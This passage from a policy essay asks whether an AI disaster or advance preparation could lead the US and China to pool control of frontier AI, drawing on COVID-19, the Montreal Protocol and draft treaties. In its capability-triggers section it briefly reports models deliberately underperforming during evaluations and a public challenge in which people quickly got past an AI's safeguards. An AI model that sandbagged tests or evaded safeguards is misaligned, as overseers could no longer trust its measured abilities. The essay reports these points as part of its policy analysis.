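Blame was only one cause of the failure to cooperate. The two countries had been in a trade war since 2018, and both would probably have put their own citizens first even if the virus had arisen naturally in a third country. But the dispute over the virus's origin gave each a respectable reason not to work with the other. It also led them to draw different lessons, since a laboratory accident calls for limits on laboratories and an infection from a market for limits on the wildlife trade.

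### Soares's test

In 2021 Nate Soares advised people worried about catastrophic risks to push for sensible biosecurity policies, including a global ban on gain-of-function research. These experiments make a virus more contagious or more deadly, usually to learn how it might evolve. In 2022 he treated the pandemic as a practice run for AI, comparing biosecurity as the easy case with AI as the hard one.

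1. Gain-of-function research has few defenders. It often depends on public money, and he thought that little more than a handful of enthusiastic researchers stood behind it.
2. A pandemic that cost millions of lives and trillions of dollars should have made the danger of such research obvious.
3. Governments nevertheless came nowhere near a global ban, and some went on funding the work.
4. AI has enormous economic interests behind it, and the case for expecting a catastrophe from it is more abstract. A warning shot is therefore even less likely to lead to a ban on dangerous AI.

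Soares considered a more hopeful explanation, that governments didn't listen to people with good advice because those people were too junior. He had some sympathy for this, but asked why such people would be so much more influential by 2041 than they were in 2021.

Some of his facts need updating. The United States had already paused funding for certain gain-of-function experiments in 2014 and lifted the pause in 2017, so American policy was not simply permissive before COVID-19. Florida banned such research in 2023. In May 2025 Trump signed an order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, that ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function work in China, Iran and other countries whose oversight the United States considered inadequate. It also suspended such federally funded work at home until officials could write a stricter policy, but they missed their 120-day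 deadline. The order only asked officials to propose a plan for research without federal funding.

The order gives some support to the explanation about advisers. Jay Bhattacharya, a critic of gain-of-function research, became director of the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, shortly before Trump signed the order. The White House also cited a suspected laboratory accident in Wuhan in its case for the order. People who thought they knew the cause were more willing to restrict the activity they blamed.

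Soares's claim that governments had done almost nothing is therefore out of date for the United States, but he is still right that there is no global ban. The order is domestic policy that a later president can reverse, and it withholds US funding for research in China without any agreement with China. The Pandemic Agreement only requires states to manage laboratory risks under their own rules.

### Replies to the argument

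Several people replied that COVID-19 is only one case, and that governments are large and inconsistent and can fail at an easy task while succeeding at a harder one. One commenter thought this left perhaps a 10 per cent chance of a sane response to AI. Others listed successes such as fixing the Y2K computer fault and the programme under which the United States paid to secure and dismantle Soviet nuclear weapons after the Cold War. That programme brought former enemies together to work inside secret facilities, but the Soviet side had just collapsed and needed the money.

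The limits on nuclear proliferation are a better counterexample. Many countries had stronger reasons to want atomic bombs than anyone has to want gain-of-function research, yet only nine have them. Another commenter pointed out that this worked because the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to keep the weapons from others, and many smaller states depended on one of them for protection. The United States and China might similarly agree to keep frontier AI from everyone else. That would make the world safer in some respects, but each would still control its own programme, as the nuclear powers do.

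The philosopher Anders Sandberg reportedly concluded that things are easy to ban when nobody really wants them. Chemical weapons fit this well, since armies had found them of limited use against a prepared enemy. Eliezer Yudkowsky made a related point about nuclear bombs, which do not "produce streams of gold" for their owners. Frontier AI may make its owners rich until it becomes uncontrollable. These remarks mostly strengthen Soares's argument. If few people want gain-of-function research, its survival is surprising, and AI, which many more people want, will be harder to stop.

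Another reply was that governments will take AI more seriously than disease because they see it as a matter of national security. Events since 2022 support this, but governments have mostly responded with export controls and subsidies. Security agencies can act quickly and have large budgets, but they are also trained to regard a rival's gain as a loss, so their involvement makes each state more likely to keep control of its own AI instead of sharing it.

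Some commenters doubted that anyone had tried very hard to get a ban. Soares spoke of a valiant effort, but one reader pointed out that nobody in the discussion had listed its campaigns or policy papers. Another said that people who work in politics expect a major reform to take 6 to 10 years. By that standard, 2022 was too early for a verdict. But a reform that takes 10 years may come too late for AI, so this reply is a better defense of governments' competence than of relying on a warning shot.

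Soares may also have held warning shots to too high a standard by considering only their effect on governments. Two readers suggested that an incident might instead persuade AI companies to slow down or adopt particular safety methods. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 fit this prediction.

### How much the test can tell us

COVID-19 tests governments' willingness to share control much better than their capacity to do so, because they kept functioning throughout. They closed borders, spent trillions of dollars, approved vaccines within a year and began treaty talks while Omicron was spreading. Governments that refused to share vaccines or admit investigators did so by choice. The pandemic therefore gives a good deal of support to the claim that huge losses do not make rivals cooperate, but little to the claim that severe disasters leave governments unable to act, at least at this level of mortality.

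COVID-19's unclear origin makes it a weaker test of Soares's specific claim. Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone thinks governments are equally likely to respond well or badly to disasters. If the cause is clear, governments that respond well have an 80 per cent chance of banning the activity responsible, while the others have a 10 per cent chance. A failure to ban it should then lower the person's confidence that governments respond well from 50 to about 18 per cent. If the cause is disputed, even governments that respond well might have only a 30 per cent chance of agreeing on a ban, while the others still have a 10 per cent chance. The same failure should then lower that confidence only to about 44 per cent. An AI disaster with an obvious cause might therefore turn out differently.

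The virus was also not a technology that states could have put under joint control. Nobody was developing it for profit or for an advantage over rivals, and a ban on laboratory work would not have addressed the cause of a natural outbreak. Vaccine production is a closer parallel to frontier AI. A few companies in a few countries could make the best vaccines, every government wanted them first, and a shared system to allocate them existed before any were ready. States that had just lost hundreds of thousands of citizens still secured their own supply before giving that system much.

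By late 2021, rich countries had more vaccine than they could use and gave some of it away. Sharing became easier once they had enough doses, because an extra one was worth very little at home. A government with a lead in AI may never reach that point, because it may never feel that it has enough.

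## Whether preparation can make a smaller incident enough

If rival governments prepare, a less severe AI disaster could be enough to lead them to share control. Officials who already have a treaty text and trained inspectors need less persuading than officials who would have to start from nothing. Some people think governments could act without any disaster.

### Policy windows

The political scientist John Kingdon drew on 247 interviews about American health and transport policy for *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He concluded that governments make large changes when three things coincide: officials recognise a problem, experts have a workable solution ready, and politics favours action, perhaps because the public mood has shifted or new leaders have taken office. He called this moment a policy window. Windows soon close, so change usually depends on someone who already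 has a proposal and can present it as the answer to the current problem.

A disaster can make a problem obvious and may change the politics, but it doesn't provide a solution. Opportunities for new policy can also arise without a disaster. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, thousands of researchers signed open letters about AI risks and several countries set up institutes to test AI. But Britain's 2023 summit at Bletchley Park produced only a non-binding declaration.

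Kingdon studied a single government, but pooling control of AI requires policy windows to be open in Washington and Beijing at the same time. If each window were open a fifth of the time, independently of the other, both would be open together only 4 per cent of the time. A shock that alarmed both governments would make an overlap more likely, but perhaps only for a few months.

The newsletter that credits the IAEA with the speed of the Chernobyl conventions also compares several other crises. It finds that international agreements are more likely when five conditions hold:

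- an existing institution can bring governments together and draft a treaty
- the cause is clear
- the harm crosses borders
- governments' political interests are aligned
- a solution is available

These conditions overlap, and a handful of well-known cases is too few to determine how much each one matters. The cases do suggest that the size of a disaster is a poor predictor of the response to it.

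### The Montreal Protocol

Governments acted to protect the ozone layer because of evidence of danger, before a disaster happened. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that companies once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine that destroys ozone. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet radiation, so losing it would cause more skin cancer. Nobody had yet observed the loss they predicted.

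The chemical industry lobbied against regulation for about ten years, but the United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, which was fairly easy because other propellants were available. Meanwhile, the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) brought governments and scientists together, and in March 1985 states adopted the Vienna Convention. It committed them to research and cooperation but did not restrict any chemical.

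Two months later, British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling sharply each spring. This "ozone hole" alarmed the public, but scientists had not established its cause when diplomats negotiated the next treaty, the Montreal Protocol. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the hole had little influence on the talks. Governments adopted the protocol on 16 September 1987, 13 years after Molina and Rowland's paper. It took effect in January 1989 and required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century.

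Substitutes helped to turn the industry from an opponent into a supporter. DuPont, the largest producer, had cut back its research on them in the early 1980s, when regulation looked unlikely. In 1986 it said that it could have substitutes in about five years if there was a market for them, so it did not already have profitable ones, though people sometimes say it did. An international treaty would create that market and impose the same costs on DuPont's foreign competitors. In March 1988, once the evidence against CFCs was stronger, DuPont announced that it would stop making them.

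The politics were also favourable. President Reagan generally opposed regulation, but his secretary of state, George Shultz, found the science convincing and supported a strong treaty. American officials calculated that reducing CFCs would be worth the cost to the United States even if no other country did the same. Mostafa Tolba, the head of UNEP, helped governments reach compromises.

The protocol restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and its members could tighten it as the science improved. A two-thirds majority that accounted for at least half of all consumption could deepen the cuts for every member, including those that had voted against. In practice, members have relied on consensus. In 1990 they agreed to phase out CFCs completely and created a fund to help poorer countries pay for the change. China joined the following year. Every country has now ratified the protocol,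 and the world has phased out 98 per cent of ozone-depleting substances compared with 1990.

The United States and the Soviet Union both accepted these rules, including the vote that neither could veto. Rival states can therefore share some decisions about a dangerous technology without a disaster to prompt them, at least when they lose little by giving it up.

### What AI has in common with the ozone problem

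| Condition | Ozone in 1987 | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Existing institution | UNEP had prepared the talks for years | No body has both the technical staff and the trust of Washington and Beijing |
| Clear cause | Good theory and laboratory evidence, but no proof that CFCs had caused the hole | Often provable when a developer runs the model, much harder when anyone can download it |
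| Cross-border harm | CFCs from any country damaged ozone everywhere | Loss of control would threaten everyone, but many other harms stay local |
| Aligned politics | The largest producer wanted its rivals under the same rules | Both governments want to lead |
| Available solution | Substitutes within about five years | Draft treaties and basic inspections, but no equally profitable substitute |

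AI resembles CFCs most in its supply chain. A few companies make the advanced chips that frontier AI needs, just as a few made most of the world's CFCs. Governments could therefore use export controls against countries outside an agreement, much as the Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that hadn't joined.

The lack of a substitute for more capable AI is a more serious problem. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues is meant to reduce the cost of stopping by leaving existing AI in use and allowing specialised systems such as self-driving cars. Companies could keep earning money from what they had already built. But a government that wants more capable AI for its armed forces cannot get the same advantage from existing models.

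Acting alone is also much less attractive with AI than it was with CFCs. The United States would have benefited from cutting its own CFCs, but Scher and colleagues estimate that if it paused AI development, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in only about six months.

States also have less time to act on AI than they had on ozone. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that ozone depletion was slow and roughly linear, while AI progress is fast and exponential. States had time to begin with an ozone treaty that only promised research. Finke therefore recommends that an AI agreement restrict development from the start and leave only the conditions for relaxing those restrictions to be settled later.

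### Krueger's case for acting without a disaster

The AI researcher David Krueger helped set up the UK government's AI Safety Institute. Mattila's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* reports that Krueger thinks human extinction is more likely than not unless governments change course. In 2026 Krueger argued that governments could change course without a disaster.

Krueger says concern about AI has grown throughout the more than 15 years he has followed the subject, and very quickly since the start of 2026. He thinks most people who seem indifferent are not paying attention or do not understand the situation, so public statements by experts, job losses or a fairly harmless incident such as the Hugging Face attack could be enough to change their minds.

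Krueger has argued more recently that people compare AI with the wrong disasters. Politicians could usually wait for an accident before regulating an industry, because their own lives were not at stake. But a single AI incident could kill everyone, including them, and there might be no smaller one first. He expects leaders who understand this to take AI as seriously as a possible war with a rival power.

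He compares AI to nuclear weapons, whose destructive power governments recognised before anyone had detonated one. He adds that after the Second World War the United States and the Soviet Union both at least claimed to want complete nuclear disarmament and disagreed only about the details.

This comparison weakens Krueger's argument more than it supports it. The American government responded to the danger by secretly building the bomb, and the Baruch Plan failed over the basic question of who would give up what first. Nuclear war also threatened the leaders themselves, yet they went on to build thousands more weapons. Krueger gives leaders a good reason to act early, but not to act together, because a leader who sees AI as a possible war may decide to arm.

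One reader objected that most people's beliefs are emotional and change in response to visceral events rather than abstract predictions. But the reader thought the warning could be fictional, such as a detailed scenario, a film or a video game. Stories may well make people afraid of AI, though governments would have trouble basing a treaty on a work of fiction.

*Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* argues, contrary to Krueger, that people tend not to act on known risks until something shocks them. It gives the example of its writer, who ignored the risks of an unhealthy habit until a routine blood test showed high levels of fat, then changed almost immediately. The example partly supports Krueger, because the test did no harm. A clear enough measurement of what an AI can do might likewise persuade a government to act before the AI hurts anyone.

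### Draft treaties

A draft treaty shortens the negotiations after an incident. The draft by Scher and colleagues sets out limits on training, rules for inspection and a timetable for disputes. A state accused of cheating would have five days to respond, half the time allowed under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Negotiators could change any of this, but they would start with a list of questions to settle.

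An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement. Neither could amend it without the other's consent. A state could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but in that time it would have to hand over or disable its large groups of AI chips and its chip-making equipment. Under these terms, states would pool control, since no government could resume frontier development alone.

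A departing state might not obey. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's chips. The switches would make withdrawal much harder, but would also give each side a tempting target in a crisis.

They also describe one way states could reach the agreement in stages, without recommending it. The United States and China would first issue a joint declaration, promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, and start tracking chips. They would then set up secure communications, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most important systems, and announce large training runs in advance. After that, they would negotiate limits and test ways of checking them. Once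 the agreement was in force, they would use the time to solve the safety problems and, if they succeeded, build superintelligence safely.

The incident channel promised in 2026 belongs to the second stage, so the two governments would not be starting from the beginning if a new incident occurred. Early stages are useful even if later ones never happen. But the stages have no dates, and AI would keep improving until the limits took effect. A government could also use the early stages to look cooperative while it waited to see whether it was winning.

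### Exit terms

Easy exit terms could persuade a reluctant state to sign sooner. Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties could not agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. Any state could leave earlier with four months' notice if extraordinary events required it.

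The four-month figure is based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. Finke includes a right to withdraw only because a country outside the agreement might acquire enough chips to catch up, and members would then need to be able to respond in time.

A smaller incident might persuade a government to accept these exit terms, partly because it gives up less than it would under the draft by Scher and colleagues. But if it can resume development after four months, it has accepted an agreed limit rather than pooled control.

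### Verification

Preparing verification methods shortens the time between signing an agreement and being able to enforce it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates how soon various methods could be ready. Inspectors could visit data centres, count chips and install cameras as soon as governments let them in. Engineers would probably need less than two years to design and test a tamper-resistant processor that monitors a chip's work. They could then add it to existing chips. Most other methods need years of research.

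One of the more promising ideas is to slow the connections between small groups of chips. The chips in a group of 128 could exchange data quickly with each other but send little outside the group. They could still run an AI that answers questions, but could not contribute efficiently to a large training run elsewhere.

Suppose governments waited for a disaster, negotiated for 41 months, as they did over the Pandemic Agreement, and only then spent two years developing the monitoring processor. They could not begin installing it until 65 months after the disaster. If they had a text ready and relied on ordinary inspections at first, they might start inspecting within five months, the time the Chernobyl conventions took.

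Ordinary inspections require much more trust or pressure, because foreigners would have to enter sensitive sites. The inspections would also miss hidden chips. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s, a powerful Nvidia chip, into China. Their draft would require any group of more than 16 such chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a monitored facility. Governments can start tracking chips now without an agreement, and records made before a crisis would be more useful than ones reconstructed afterwards.

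### Capability triggers

A capability trigger is a test result that governments agree in advance to act on, even if no one has been harmed. It shortens the argument about whether an event is serious enough. For example, states might agree to halt development when an AI can copy itself and survive without human help, or carry out cyberattacks above a certain level. If they kept to the agreement, the trigger threshold could fall to an event that killed nobody.

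The difficulty is choosing a test. The amount of computation used in training is fairly easy to check but is a poor guide to how dangerous a system is. Finke, writing about when to relax limits, notes that accurate conditions are generally harder to verify, and that companies would work hard to meet the conditions whether or not this served the conditions' purpose. People who wanted the limits to continue could cheat too, even by deliberately causing incidents.

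Tests can also give false reassurance. Finke describes one in which people spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to get past an AI's safeguards, and none obtained harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. An AI might also hide its abilities, since researchers have already seen models perform worse on purpose during evaluations.

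Powerful states can ignore a trigger even when the measurement is clear. Members of the euro had agreed to keep government deficits below 3 per cent of national income, largely because Germany insisted. France and Germany then broke the limit, and in November 2003 finance ministers suspended the disciplinary procedure against them. A capability trigger would be easier to ignore, because experts could also dispute the test.

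### Investigation and crisis channels

Agreements on how to investigate incidents speed up attribution. Under international aviation rules, the country where an airliner crashes normally leads the inquiry, and the country that built the aircraft may take part. After a Boeing crashed in southern China in March 2022, killing all 132 people on board, American investigators helped examine its flight recorders. But three years later China had not published a final report. Rules agreed in advance can give a rival's experts access to an investigation, but they don't guarantee that the findings will be released.

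After an AI incident, investigators would mainly need the developer's records. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* says that not all companies keep these records, and that companies might conceal them or struggle to piece together a plot that someone had spread across several accounts and models. Governments could decide before an incident which records companies must keep and who may see them.

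A crisis channel lets a rival learn sooner what happened, and might keep it from mistaking an accident for an attack. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that almost two months after the United States and China promised such a channel, they had still not said publicly what would follow an alert.

The officials would also need information to report. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents, and that bills to change this have stalled in Congress. The main American testing agency has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. China's government has more power over its companies but divides their supervision among several agencies.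 The US and China could each fix these problems without negotiating with the other.

### Plans without political will

Even a much better draft would not create the political will an agreement needs. The Baruch Plan was detailed and ready within months of Hiroshima, and it failed. Preparation helps most when governments are already close to wanting an agreement.

The Montreal Protocol shows that preparation can also bring countries' interests closer together. The prospect of substitutes, the trade restrictions and later the fund all changed what countries and companies stood to gain. An AI agreement that guaranteed both rivals a share of the benefits might do more than detailed inspection plans to reduce how severe an incident must be before they agree to share control.

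### Badly aimed control

Having a plan ready helps its supporters after a disaster, even if the plan has little to do with the disaster. In 1998, several people who later held senior posts under President George W. Bush urged the removal of Saddam Hussein's government in Iraq, and Congress made it official policy that year. After al-Qaeda's attacks of 11 September 2001, the public was willing to support military action. The United States invaded Iraq 18 months later, although the official inquiry into the attacks found no evidence that Iraq had helped to carry them out.

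Soares and Yudkowsky hope that politicians might use a minor AI disaster in the same way, to ban superintelligence. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that people in governments around the world would have to be prepared for such a disaster. But others will be preparing too, and the same disaster could help officials who want to nationalise AI companies, expand surveillance or attack a rival's data centres. This is a reason to have a well-designed agreement ready and to argue for it openly beforehand, when people have time to find its faults.

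Control adopted in a panic can also outlast the panic. Congress passed the Patriot Act, which expanded government surveillance, within seven weeks of the September 11 attacks. It gave 16 of the new powers an expiry date, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. A five-year limit on an AI agreement might not stop it from becoming permanent either.

Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement could help authoritarian governments, because it centralises computing power and tracks researchers. They reply that without an agreement, between one and ten people might control a superintelligence. This is a good reply if superintelligence is likely soon and people could control it. If superintelligence is far off, the world would suffer the harms of surveillance for much less benefit.

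The draft also allows members to sabotage, seize or bomb facilities as a last resort to stop someone from building superintelligence. The Executive Council would review each attack, so the United States and China would help judge their own attacks. Under this rule, frightened leaders with weak evidence could do great damage.

### Hoping for a disaster

Some people who worry about AI openly hope for a warning shot. John Sherman, a former director of public engagement at the Center for AI Safety, has said he hopes that something bad happens and that AI is undeniably the cause. Krueger calls such hopes grim and asks how anyone would explain to the public that experts had let people die because they thought everyone else was too stupid to understand the danger.

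The hope may also be misplaced. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* argues that several warning shots have already failed because even experts disagreed about what was happening. Someone who expects a disaster to persuade people has less reason to spend time on treaties, tests or public argument, and may even come to see fixing a small fault as a lost opportunity. But a person can think a disaster would change politics without wanting one, just as a hospital can plan for an earthquake.

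People who need an incident to be alarming have a reason to exaggerate it. Exaggeration could strengthen the Lemoine effect by getting officials used to dismissing alarms.
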